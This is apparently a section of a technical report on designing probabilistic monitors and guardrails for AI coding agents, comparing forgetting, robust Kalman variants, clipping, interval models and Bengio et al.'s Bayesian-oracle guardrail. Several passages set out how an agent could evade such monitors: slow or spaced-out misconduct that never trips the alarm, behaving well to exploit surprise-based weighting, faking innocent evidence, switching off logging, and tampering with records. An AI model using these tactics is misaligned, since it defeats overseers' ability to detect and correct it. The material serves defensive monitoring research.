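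In *On robustness of discrete time optimal filters*, Kleptsyna and Veretennikov (2018) also allow errors in both parts and obtain a bound that holds for runs of any length. They require the errors to be small for every possible state and observation, and each observation to have little influence on the belief. They note that the second requirement appears to fail even for ordinary Gaussian noise.

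A third approach is to change the filter. *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) describes a monitor that mixes its belief with a uniform distribution after every prediction, so that it never gives any state a negligible probability. For a fixed-state monitor with two states, giving the uniform distribution a weight of 2% is the same as assuming a switching probability of 0.01. The paper's guarantee relies on informative observations rather than a hidden state that changes quickly. This suits a monitor's designers, who can add better sensors but usually cannot change how often the agent's state switches. The guarantee also covers processes whose dynamics vary slightly from step to step because of outside influences.

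The guarantee is weak when each observation gives little information. Suppose the firing rates are again 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, and the error in the transition model is a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.001. With the mixing weight that Even-Dar and colleagues recommend, the theorem limits the average divergence between the right belief and the monitor's belief to about 16, which is looser than the limit of 7.2 from mixing alone.

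All these theorems also assume that the true process moves among the states on the monitor's list. The broken tool violates that assumption, and so does the obedient agent in the badly organised project if "obedient" covers agents with very different firing rates. Forgetting keeps the monitor from becoming certain that this agent is outside its instructions, but the monitor's belief still leans toward O on most steps.

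### What forgetting costs

Forgetting reduces the influence of real evidence as well as that of modelling errors. It leaves new observations at full strength and weakens them as they age, whereas a power posterior weakens each observation when it arrives. Forgetting therefore makes little difference to how the filter responds to a burst of suspicious behaviour. Six firings in a row raise the belief in O from 0.5 to above 0.9 whether the state is fixed or switches with probability 0.01.

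Slow misconduct is different. Suppose an agent works against its instructions so carefully that each action is only 1% more probable under O than under W. Each step then adds about 0.01 to the log-odds of O. In a fixed-state monitor, the total reaches 2.2 after 220 steps, enough to raise an alarm set at a belief of 0.9. After 1,000 steps it reaches 10, which corresponds to a belief of 0.99995.

With a switching probability of 0.01, the log-odds level off at about 0.48, or a belief of 0.62, because at that point each prediction removes as much as each observation adds. The belief gets close to that level within about 200 steps and stays there, so the alarm never sounds, even if the agent continues for a million steps.

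An agent could also space out its misconduct. Suppose it takes five harmful actions, 200 steps apart, each adding 2 to the log-odds, and the steps between them provide no evidence either way. If the monitor uses a switching probability of 0.01, its belief rises to about 0.88 after each action and falls almost to 0.5 before the next. A fixed-state monitor's belief passes 0.9 at the second action, and its log-odds reach 10 at the fifth.

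### Choosing how fast to forget

The natural choice for the switching probability is the actual rate at which the agent's state changes. A value of 0.01 implies about ten changes in a run of 1,000 steps, which seems too many for most coding agents. A designer who expects roughly one change would choose 0.001.

The table compares several choices. In the second column, the indicator does not fire for 1,000 steps and then fires at every step. The next two columns show the effect of steady evidence of 0.01 per step, and the last column covers a long run with the broken tool.

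| Switching probability | Firings until O is above 0.5 | Belief that slow evidence leads to | Steps until slow evidence passes 0.9 | Steps on which the monitor is over 99% sure of a false state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.52 | never | none |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.62 | never | none |
| 0.001 | 14 | 0.91 | 412 | about 5% |
| 0.0001 | 19 | 0.99 | 228 | about 27% |
| 0 | 1,001 | approaches 1 | 220 | approaches 100% |

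A little forgetting is enough to fix the slow reaction to a sudden change. Going from a fixed state to a switching probability of 0.0001 cuts the delay from 1,001 firings to 19, and slow evidence still raises the alarm almost as early. The main reason to forget faster is that a longer memory gives an error in the model more time to turn into false certainty (last column).

Even-Dar and colleagues suggest setting the mixing weight to the error in the transition model divided by the logarithm of the number of states. This requires an upper limit on that error, which the designers of an agent monitor would have to guess. The rule is also designed to keep the belief accurate on average, and doesn't account for the extra harm from missing a patient agent.

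Another option is the cumulative sum, which discards only evidence in the agent's favour when it resets to zero. After 1,000 silent steps, six firings bring it to log-odds of 2.2, and slow evidence brings it there in 220 steps, the same as for the fixed-state monitor. But with the threshold at 2.2, an agent in W sets off a false alarm after 126 steps on average, and the agent with the broken tool does so after 42. To make these alarms rarer, the designer would have to raise the threshold considerably, which would again delay the detection of slow misconduct.

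A monitor can also run several filters side by side, since a two-state filter takes very little compute. One with a switching probability of 0.01 could detect sudden changes, while another with 0.0001 could pick up evidence that builds slowly. Each needs its own threshold, because the second reaches extreme beliefs more easily. If each filter alone raises a false alarm in 1% of obedient runs, at least one of the two will do so in at most 2%. Keeping the alarms separate is probably better than merging the filters into one belief with Bayes' rule. Merging would favour whichever switching probability best predicts the indicator, and might discount the second filter before it had collected enough evidence. Agreement between the filters is only weak confirmation, because they assume the same firing rates and will make the same mistakes.

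No forgetting rate can distinguish slow misconduct from a small error in the observation model. If the monitor misjudges an obedient agent's actions by 1%, always towards misconduct, its log-odds also rise by 0.01 per step, and the slow filter will assign that agent the same probability of misconduct as a guilty one. Designers can check for this error by running the slow filter on similar tasks with agents they have good reason to trust. If the log-odds rise for those agents too, the observation model is probably wrong. Misconduct is more likely if they rise only for the suspected agent, though that agent's task may just be unusual.

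## How do robust filters handle surprising observations and wrong dynamics?

Many robust filters respond to surprise, the gap between what the model predicted and what the monitor observed. A power posterior, by contrast, gives every new observation the same reduced weight, and forgetting weakens old observations whether or not they fitted the model. Engineers developed most robust filtering methods for the Kalman filter, which tracks physical quantities such as the position of an aircraft. Some of these methods carry over to a monitor with two states, but others would discount the observations that matter most.

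### The Kalman filter and divergence

Rudolf Kalman introduced the Kalman filter in 1960 to estimate hidden quantities that can take any value. A monitor could use it to track an agent's underlying level of suspicion from a noisy score at each step. The belief is a normal distribution, so the filter stores only a mean m and a variance P. In its simplest form, the filter assumes that the hidden quantity changes by a random amount with variance Q at each step, and that each observation y is the hidden quantity plus noise with variance R.

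Predict: m′ = m and P′ = P + Q

Update: new m = m′ + K × (y − m′) and new P = (1 − K) × P′, where K = P′/(P′ + R)

The number K is the gain, the share of the surprise by which the filter corrects its mean.

The observation affects the new mean but not the new variance, so the stated uncertainty shrinks on the same schedule whether the predictions are good or bad. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) attributes this to the filter's assumption that its model is correct. If Q is too small, the gain becomes so low that new data barely move the mean, and the real error can grow while the stated error stays small. Engineers have called this problem "divergence" since the 1960s.

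Suppose Q = 0.0001 and R = 1. The gain settles at about 0.01 and the stated standard deviation at 0.1. If the hidden quantity then jumps by 10, the filter closes only 1% of the remaining gap at each step, so it takes about 70 steps to halve the error. The stated standard deviation stays at 0.1 throughout, although the error just after the jump is 100 times as large. A fixed-state monitor has the same fault when it needs 1,001 firings to detect a change after 1,000 silent steps.

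### Giving surprising observations less weight

Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, propose the weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF. It raises the likelihood to a power, as a power posterior does, but chooses a new power for every observation:

1. Predict the observation, which here is m′.
2. Compute the weight w = 1/(1 + (y − m′)²/c²), where c is a constant.
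3. Raise the likelihood to the power w, which has the same effect as replacing R with R/w.
4. Update as usual.

An observation that misses the prediction by exactly c gets a weight of one half.

Suppose the predicted mean is 0, the predicted variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the observation is 10. The ordinary filter has a gain of 1/2, so its mean moves to 5 and its variance falls to 0.5. This is strange because 5 is five standard deviations from both the prediction and the observation. With c = 2, WoLF gives the observation a weight of 1/(1 + 100/4) = 1/26. The gain is then 1/27, so the mean moves to 10/27 ≈ 0.37 and the variance falls only to 0.96.

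| Observation | Ordinary mean | Weighted mean | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The ordinary variance is 0.5 in every row. The weighted mean moves furthest for an observation of about 2.8, and more extreme observations move it less and less. Duran-Martin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the belief after a corrupted observation with the belief after the true one. They prove that a single corrupted observation can make this divergence arbitrarily large in a Kalman filter, but not in WoLF. The proof requires only that w, and w times the size of the observation, stay below some limit.

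Across 500 simulated trials of 1,000 steps each, WoLF tracked an object in two dimensions more closely than the Kalman filter did. This held both when the measurement errors had very heavy tails and when 5% of measurements were twice the true position. A rival filter that detects and rejects outliers worked well only on the doubled measurements, where it took 3.7 times as long to run as the Kalman filter. WoLF took no longer than the Kalman filter. In another test, the filters trained small neural networks on data in which 10% of the target values were random numbers. On one dataset, the ordinary filter's error was about three times WoLF's.

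A second version of WoLF uses a hard threshold, giving full weight to observations below it and none to those above. On the doubled measurements, this version wrongly rejected about 7% of observations, which sometimes made its errors much larger. Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that WoLF isn't robust to sudden changes in the hidden quantity itself. In the tracking tests, they chose c on the first trial by minimising the error against the true position. Designers of an agent monitor rarely know the true state, so they would need labelled runs to do the same.

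*Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (Reimann and Reich, 2026) presents a related filter whose default setting needs no such tuning. An observation's effect on the mean also shrinks to zero as the surprise grows. However, the filter's weights can be as high as 2, and with one measurement per step the default gives an average weight of 1.31 when the model is correct, which makes the filter overconfident about good data. The paper's simulations also show a trade-off between robustness and stability, since a filter that discounts too many observations can lose track of the hidden quantity.

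### Inflating the uncertainty

Covariance inflation can help an overconfident filter recover by multiplying its predicted variance by a number above 1, or adding to it, so that the gain can't become too low.

In the example with Q = 0.0001, suppose the filter increases its old variance by 10% at every prediction. The gain settles at about 0.09 instead of 0.01, and after a jump the filter closes half the gap in about 7 steps instead of 70. But when nothing has changed, its typical error is 0.22 instead of 0.10, because it follows more of the noise. Forgetting in a two-state monitor involves the same compromise.

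Inflation is common in weather forecasting, where filters represent the belief with a small set of simulated states. Duran-Martin and colleagues used it when tracking 100 variables with only 20 simulated states, and found that down-weighting outliers still helped. Inflation alone makes outliers more harmful because it raises the gain for faulty observations too.

Another option is to increase a filter's uncertainty only when the data suggest a change. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) combines WoLF with a method that resets the belief after an abrupt change. In a test with heavy-tailed noise, the version without WoLF treated noise as change and divided the data into too many segments.

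Shen and colleagues object that most inflation methods require the designer to know in advance how the model might be wrong. The 10% in the example suits jumps of a certain size and frequency, but the method gives the designer no way to tell whether the actual jumps will be like that.

### Preparing for the worst noise

Another approach is to limit the error under the worst possible noise, without trying to find the right noise distribution. The H-infinity filter minimises the largest average squared error that any disturbance of limited total size could cause. It also tolerates small errors in the assumed dynamics. But it doesn't use anything the designer knows about which disturbances are likely, so it can be too cautious when the noise is ordinary.

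*Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite-Horizon* (Kargin, Malik and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise between the Kalman filter and the H-infinity filter. The designer starts with a best guess at the noise distribution and chooses a radius around it. The method then finds the filter with the smallest worst-case average squared error over all distributions within that radius. The distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that values drawn from the first would have to move to become draws from the second. With a radius of zero, the result is the Kalman filter, and as the radius grows without limit, it becomes the H-infinity filter.

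Earlier filters of this type mostly guarded against a bad distribution at each step separately. This one also allows for noise that is correlated over time, such as when one decision makes an agent's indicator fire three times.

In a simulated tracking problem with 1,000 trials of 50 steps, the Kalman filter had the lowest error when the noise was independent, as it assumes. The distributionally robust filter had the lowest error when the noise was correlated and under the noise that was worst for it. A larger radius weakens the guarantee. In the same problem, the worst-case error rose from 0.79 at a radius of 0.01 to 3.5 at 1 and 34 at 5. The fixed-length version of the filter took 195 seconds to compute for 100 steps and was impractical for 1,000, but a version for runs of any length took 6.6 seconds.

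These filters protect against noise that is moderately worse than expected over the whole run, but not against a single absurd reading, which is the problem WoLF addresses. If the best guess is a normal distribution, the optimal robust filter is linear, so an observation of 100 still moves the estimate ten times as far as an observation of 10. A designer also has no obvious way to set the radius for an AI agent. The next section considers sets of discrete models, where the designer can at least list the possibilities.

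Kargin and colleagues also prove that this robustness matters only for estimates made during the run. If the assumed noise is uncorrelated, an analyst who waits for all the observations can't improve on the ordinary estimate, whatever the radius.

### Letting a poor fit widen the belief

WoLF treats a surprising observation as faulty, whereas inflation allows for a change in the hidden quantity. A single surprising observation isn't enough to show which has happened. Predictively oriented (PrO) filtering, which Shen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, responds by increasing its uncertainty until later observations make this clear.

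As the power posterior with η = 1, Bayes' rule chooses the belief b that minimises

the average over b of −log L(y, s) + the divergence of b from the predicted belief

where L(y, s) is the likelihood of observation y in state s. PrO filtering takes the average before the logarithm:

−log of the average over b of L(y, s) + the divergence of b from the predicted belief

The first loss scores each state's prediction separately, so as data accumulate, nearly all the probability goes to the state that predicts best. The second scores the combined prediction of all the states. If the data vary more than any single state predicts, a belief spread over several states can fit them better than any one state does, so the belief stays spread out. In a model with a fixed hidden quantity, a PrO posterior concentrates on a single value if and only if the model is correct.

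SafeBayes avoids scoring mixtures because they can hide bad models, while PrO filtering remains uncertain when a mixture is needed.

For the observation of 10, minimising the PrO loss over normal distributions gives a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 8.07. The ordinary filter and WoLF both reduce the variance, but the PrO update increases it eightfold. Shen and colleagues prove that, from the same starting belief, one PrO update never moves the mean further than a Kalman update does. For a single hidden quantity, it also never leaves a smaller variance than the Kalman update.

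The table shows what happens if the hidden quantity really has moved and the observation is 10 at every step. It assumes Q = 0 and gives variances in brackets.

| Step | Ordinary | WoLF | PrO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.96) | 0.99 (8.1) |
| 2 | 6.67 (0.33) | 0.74 (0.93) | 3.80 (16.9) |
| 3 | 7.50 (0.25) | 1.11 (0.89) | 7.57 (9.9) |
| 4 | 8.00 (0.20) | 1.47 (0.85) | 9.27 (3.3) |

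By the fourth step, the PrO filter's mean is closest to 10 and WoLF's has hardly moved. But if the first 10 was a fault and the second observation is 0, the means after two steps are 3.33 for the ordinary filter, 0.19 for WoLF and 0.30 for PrO. PrO filtering ignores an isolated fault nearly as well as WoLF does and follows a real change much better.

Shen and colleagues' experiments show a similar pattern. They repeated the tracking problem 500 times with each of three faults. WoLF had the lowest error when the measurements contained outliers. PrO filtering did better when the object's motion was more erratic than the model assumed, and especially when the object made unexpected manoeuvres. They also simulated a 60-variable model of the atmosphere whose driving forces occasionally switched, which the filters' models did not account for. The threshold version of WoLF and the rival filter that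 rejects outliers did worse than an ordinary filter in this simulation, because their predictions were wrong after a switch and they kept rejecting correct observations.

Kean, Shen and Oates (2026), in *An Unscented PrO Kalman Filter*, found that the original PrO filter works badly when the dynamics curve sharply, because it approximates them by a straight line around the current mean. Their new version instead passes a spread of sample points through the equations themselves. In one such case, it had less than a third of the original's squared error over 100 runs. In a smaller test with 10 variables, an ordinary filter was slightly more accurate than the new version (a total squared error of 796 against 943), but the new version's stated uncertainty was better, scoring 45 against 74, where lower is better. It was still very overconfident, since a filter with the same average error and a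 suitable constant variance would have scored about 2.4.

PrO filters have no constants to tune, but they ran about 50 times slower than ordinary filters in these tests. That probably wouldn't matter for an agent that takes seconds over each step. A greater concern is that there is no theory yet showing how accurate or stable these filters are over long runs.

### A PrO belief in a two-state monitor

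The PrO loss also works with the states W and O. Minimising it changes the log-odds of O by

(likelihood under O − likelihood under W) / probability of the observation under the new belief

With firing rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and a belief near 0.5, each firing adds about 0.4 to the log-odds and each silence subtracts about 0.4, almost as under Bayes' rule. But when the belief in O is close to 1, a firing adds only 0.33 and a silence subtracts 0.50. The agent with the broken tool fires half the time, so the updates now tend to push the belief back toward the middle. In a long run with a fixed state, the belief is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the monitor is more than 99% sure of either state on only about 2% of steps.

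The results are worse for the obedient agent in the badly organised project, whose indicator fires 55% of the time. The average PrO belief in O is about 0.75, because a mixture of 75% O and 25% W predicts that firing rate, whereas Bayes' rule would take the belief to 1. But the PrO belief fluctuates and exceeds 0.9 on roughly 40% of steps, so a rule that stops the agent above 0.9 would soon do so.

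A belief of 0.75 is also hard to interpret here. It is the mixture of the two states that best predicts the indicator, which isn't the same as a 75% probability that the agent is outside its instructions. PrO filtering aims to calibrate predictions of observations, but an overseer needs a calibrated probability of the hidden state.

### Clipping the evidence

In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber published the best-known robust method for comparing two hypotheses. It is a version of the probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios as a fixed-state monitor does. Huber supposed that, under each hypothesis, a small fraction ε of the observations could come from any distribution. The test with the best worst-case performance uses the same sum, but clips each likelihood ratio to keep it between a lower and an upper limit, which depend on ε.

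If ε is 0.05 in the running example, the firing rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.43 under W and as low as 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 under O. The clipped ratio is 0.57/0.43 = 1.33, so each firing adds 0.28 to the log-odds instead of 0.405, and each silence subtracts 0.28 instead of 0.405. With a single yes-or-no indicator, clipping is the same as using a power posterior with η = 0.70.

Clipping differs from a power posterior when some observations are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose the monitor also records attempts to switch off logging, and its model assigns them a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step for an agent within its instructions and 1 in 10 for an agent outside them. One attempt then multiplies the odds of O by 1,000. The table shows how the effect of one attempt changes with ε. It uses Zhang's figure of 1.9% as the prior and ignores all other evidence.

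| Fraction of steps that could be anything (ε) | Upper limit on the ratio | Belief in O after one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 0.16 |

If 1% of an obedient agent's steps could be anything, all of those steps could be attempts to switch off logging. Such attempts would then be 100 times as common as the model predicts, so one attempt would be fairly weak evidence that the agent is disobedient.

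With clipping, an extreme observation always counts at least as much as a moderate one, whereas WoLF's weight falls so fast that an observation of 100 has less effect than an observation of 1. However, Duran-Martin and colleagues found that a filter that clips large surprises was more sensitive to the choice of threshold than filters that ignore them, although its best results were about as good. Even when clipped, faulty observations still add up if there are enough of them.

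### When the surprise is the misconduct

Robust filters suit problems in which extreme observations are usually errors. For example, Duran-Martin applies WoLF to several years of stock-index returns that include two erroneous data points, which the filter should ignore. But an extreme observation of an AI agent, such as an attempt to switch off logging, could be what the overseer installed the monitor to catch. With ε = 0.01, the monitor's belief after one such attempt is 0.95 without clipping and 0.16 with it. With clipping, the agent would have to make three attempts to trigger an alarm set at 0.9.

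Weights based on surprise have a further weakness, because they depend on what the monitor already believes. With a belief of 1.9% in O, the monitor expects an attempt to switch off logging on about 1 step in 500. After a long period of good behaviour has reduced the belief to 0.01%, it expects one on about 1 step in 9,000. An attempt is then more surprising, so a filter like WoLF would give it less weight. An agent could exploit this by behaving well until it was ready to act.

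Still, giving the observation its full weight isn't clearly right either. The ratio of 1,000 depends on the claim that obedient agents switch off logging on only 1 step in 10,000, and such small probabilities are hard to estimate. An obedient agent might briefly stop the logging service to repair it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the designers would need about 30,000 independent steps from agents known to be obedient, with no attempts to switch off logging. If they have only 300 such steps, they can't rule out a rate of 1%, and a belief of 0.16 may be closer to what the evidence supports than 0.95.

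A monitor can also act on a low belief. If missing real misconduct is ten times as bad as pausing an agent unnecessarily, a pause is worthwhile whenever the belief in O exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. The prior of 0.019 is below that threshold, but 0.16 is above it. Part of the objection is therefore to an alarm threshold set too high for the harm at stake.

The designers can also clip evidence of innocence and evidence of guilt at different limits. The limit on evidence of innocence should be tight, because an agent can easily produce such evidence, for instance by asking permission for something harmless. Without a limit, one very innocent-looking action could cancel many suspicious ones. The limit on evidence of guilt can be looser, because an agent has little reason to fake it.

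### A separate alarm for surprising observations

Another response is to send surprising observations to a separate alarm instead of discarding them. The filter clips each one to keep its own belief usable, and a human or another system examines the original. Some older filters already detect such observations. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe one from 1984 with a "secondary decision system" that compares each observation with the filter's prediction and removes those that differ too much. A monitor would make the same comparison but also report the observations it removed.

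The alarm should cover two kinds of surprise. An attempt to switch off logging is unlikely under W but expected under O, so a simple rule can report every attempt without consulting the filter. Other observations are unlikely under both states, which suggests the agent is doing something the model doesn't include. Detecting those requires a test of the model, which a later section covers.

The main drawback is false alarms. If obedient agents try to switch off logging on 1 step in 10,000, about 9.5% of obedient runs of 1,000 steps will include at least one attempt. If the prior probability that an agent is disobedient is 1.9%, only about 17% of reported runs will involve a disobedient agent, even if every disobedient agent makes an attempt. Reviewers would examine about five obedient agents for every disobedient one, which is manageable if each review takes a minute. A looser definition of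 surprise would produce too many false reports to review. At the 7% rate of wrong rejections in the tracking test, a run of 1,000 steps would produce about 70.

A separate alarm can't replace the filter, because slow misconduct may never produce a surprising step, and only accumulated evidence can reveal it.

The review should then determine how the filter treats the observation. If the reviewer finds misconduct, the overseer no longer needs the filter's estimate. If the action was innocent, the monitor should remove the action's contribution from its log-odds, since even the clipped version counted against the agent. Designers should also record every verdict, because innocent cases show how often obedient agents take such actions, and that rate determines how much weight the filter should give the next attempt.

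## What is gained by keeping a range of models instead of one?

A robust Kalman filter can guard against every noise distribution within a chosen distance of the designer's best guess. Similarly, a two-state monitor can compute its belief under each model in a set and report the lowest and highest results. A wide gap between them means the verdict depends on details the designers don't know.

### A belief with two ends

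Suppose the designers know only that the indicator fires at a rate between 0.35 and 0.45 under W and between 0.55 and 0.65 under O, and that the rate stays the same throughout a run. The prior is still 0.5 for each state.

Suppose the monitor observes 20 firings in 40 steps, a rate of 0.5. Its belief in O is highest if the rate is 0.55 under O and 0.35 under W, because 0.55 is closer to the observed rate. One firing and one silence together are then (0.55 × 0.45)/(0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 1.088 times as probable under O as under W. Twenty such pairs give odds of 5.4 to 1, or a belief of 0.84. The opposite choice, 0.65 for O and 0.45 for W, gives a belief of 0.16. After 200 firings in 400 steps, the odds can be 21 million to 1 for or against O, so the monitor reports a range from almost 0 to almost 1 and can't tell O from W.

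The table compares these ranges with the original monitor, which assumes rates of exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

| Steps with a firing | One model, 40 steps | Range, 40 steps | One model, 400 steps | Range, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.17 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.50 | almost 0 to almost 1 |
| 52.5% | 0.69 | 0.30 to 0.92 | 0.9997 | almost 0 to almost 1 |
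| 55% | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.97 | almost 1 | 0.39 to almost 1 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The benefit of keeping a range of models is clearest at a firing rate of 52.5%, or 210 firings in 400 steps. The original monitor then assigns a 99.97% probability to the agent being outside its instructions, while the range of models still allows almost any probability. The agent with the broken tool produces 210 or more firings in about one run in six.

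A more conventional remedy would be to average over the rates in each range, treating them as equally likely. After 210 firings, this gives a belief in O of about 0.99. The belief is so high because averaging adds the assumption that the rates are equally likely, and nobody has evidence for that.

The 55% row shows a drawback, because its lower value of 0.39 depends on a rate for O that fits the data badly. That rate, 0.65, makes the 400 observations about 4,800 times less probable than a rate of 0.55 does. If the monitor dropped every rate that fits more than 100 times worse than the best rate for the same state, the lower value would rise to 0.97. This would be an improvement if the agent is in O, but a mistake for the obedient agent in the badly organised project, whose indicator also fires 55% of the time.

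The designers also have to decide whether the rates stay fixed or can vary within their ranges from one step to the next. Letting them vary widens the monitor's range of beliefs after 20 firings in 40 steps from 0.16–0.84 to 0.0002–0.9998.

### When to act on a range

With a single belief p, the overseer can compare expected losses. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 99 × p from waiting and 1 − p from acting, so acting is better whenever p is above 0.01. With a range of beliefs, a cautious overseer acts when the upper value passes 0.01, because acting is then better under at least one model in the set.

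With Zhang's figure of 1.9% as the prior, this rule would stop every agent before its first step, because the monitor would start above the threshold. Few overseers would accept that, which suggests that stopping an agent usually does more than 1/99 as much harm as a miss. The ratio makes more sense for a milder response, such as asking a person to look at the transcript.

Clearing an obedient agent also takes longer with a range. If an agent in W triggers the indicator 40% of the time, the upper value takes about 115 steps on average to fall from even odds to below 0.01, compared with 57 steps for the original monitor. If the agent triggers the indicator 45% of the time, which the designers consider normal for W, the upper value doesn't tend to fall.

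### Hidden Markov models with interval probabilities

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* applies the idea to systems whose hidden state changes. Its main example is an autonomous aircraft that must abort its landing if vehicles on the runway come too close. The monitor has only noisy camera estimates of where the vehicles are. It reports a risk, the probability that the aircraft will break a safety rule within a fixed number of steps.

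An interval hidden Markov model gives a lowest and a highest probability for each transition and each starting state. It represents the set of all ordinary hidden Markov models within these limits. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model in the set gives for the observations so far. The set is infinite, so the monitor can't try every model. Instead, it treats the unknown probabilities as choices in a decision problem and finds the choices that maximise the risk, in time polynomial in the number of observations.

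The researchers compare this monitor with an ideal one that computes the risk from the true model. They call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor does. They prove that the interval monitor is cautious if the true model lies within the intervals, because it reports the highest risk given by any model in them. Even a cautious monitor can miss a collision, because the ideal monitor also reports a low risk when the observations look harmless.

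The intervals come from a learning loop:

1. Start every interval at nearly 0 to nearly 1.
2. Run the system with its true states recorded, and narrow each interval according to how often the transition occurred.
3. Sample new sequences of observations, and compute the lowest and highest risk for each.
4. Stop if the average gap is below a chosen limit. Otherwise, collect more runs from the parts of the system that produced the widest gaps, and return to step 2.

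Step 2 moves each end of an interval by the same formula:

new end = (n × old end + k)/(n + N)

Here N is the number of times the system visited the first state, k is the number of times it then made the transition, and n is the weight given to the old interval, measured in observations. With n = 10, an interval of 0.01–0.99 narrows to 0.046–0.135 after 5 transitions in 100 visits. If new data contradict the old interval, the method uses a smaller n to adapt faster.

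If the list of states is right, the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow. But the lemma holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities while the monitor is in use. If a dangerous transition has a true probability of 0.5, the formula with n = 10 puts the upper end of its interval below 0.5 in about 18% of samples of 100 visits.

The researchers tested the method on a game of snakes and ladders, a pair of robots in which one watches the other, and the airport scenario. These systems had between 101 and 21,520 states. With the full list of states, and excluding the two largest systems, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with only modestly more false alarms. In one of the robot tests, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk on almost half the sequences, while the interval monitor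 almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small. But in a system built with dangerous sections that it rarely visits, the ordinary model sometimes assigned a low risk to very dangerous sequences. The interval monitor avoided this because its intervals stay wide where data are scarce.

On the two largest systems, no method learned a useful monitor, and one version exceeded the 12-hour time limit. The researchers suspect that they ended the learning process too early and that violations were too rare. Speed is less of a problem. For a robot system with 2,161 states, learning took about 110 seconds and each risk estimate took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary model.

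Step 2 is the main obstacle to using this method on an AI agent. A flight simulator can record every vehicle's true position, but nothing records an agent's intent. Designers can run agents with goals they chose, but those runs may not represent goals that arise by accident.

### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

The interval monitor keeps every model within its limits, however badly the model fits the current run. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead use the data to remove models from the set. Each model, which they call a theory, gives probabilities for what the monitor will observe and for harm from each action. A guardrail then blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

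The rule for choosing the estimate has one parameter, α, between 0 and 1. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a script that deletes old files, and the guardrail has four theories about it:

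| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Routine clean-up | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Slightly careless clean-up | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| The agent has misread its instructions | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| The agent is hiding evidence | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.1, only the first two theories remain and the estimate is 0.002. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the third theory and raises the estimate to 0.2, and lowering it to 0.01 adds the fourth and raises the estimate to 0.9. A Bayesian average over all four gives 0.035.

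The guarantee connects α with the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, at any step of the run. The argument has three parts:

1. If the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior doesn't rise on average.
2. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The posterior of the true theory therefore has a chance of at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior.
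3. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory and the maximum can't be lower than that theory's estimate.

The observations don't have to be independent, which helps when one decision by the agent can trigger an indicator three times. But α has to be small, below 0.00095 if the true theory has a prior of 1.9% and δ is 0.05.

Keeping several theories also helps when the data can't distinguish them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether "harm" means harm that occurs or harm that the system records. Both theories make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its prior value. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both and can block the first attempt at tampering, if tampering is harmful under the first theory. The same reasoning applies to a coding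 agent that may want to finish its task or only to appear to have finished it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the bound in a simple bandit game. In each episode, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count towards the reward. The agent is given the features but not the list, and it starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. Each reward is the number of counted features that the chosen action has, plus random noise. The agent learns from these rewards and favours actions it expects to give high rewards. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the best action's average reward, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety.

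The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. When an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that probability.

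These results make α hard to choose. For the guarantee to hold with δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 1 in 20,000 here, because each list has a prior of 1/1,024. But values near 0 blocked almost everything.

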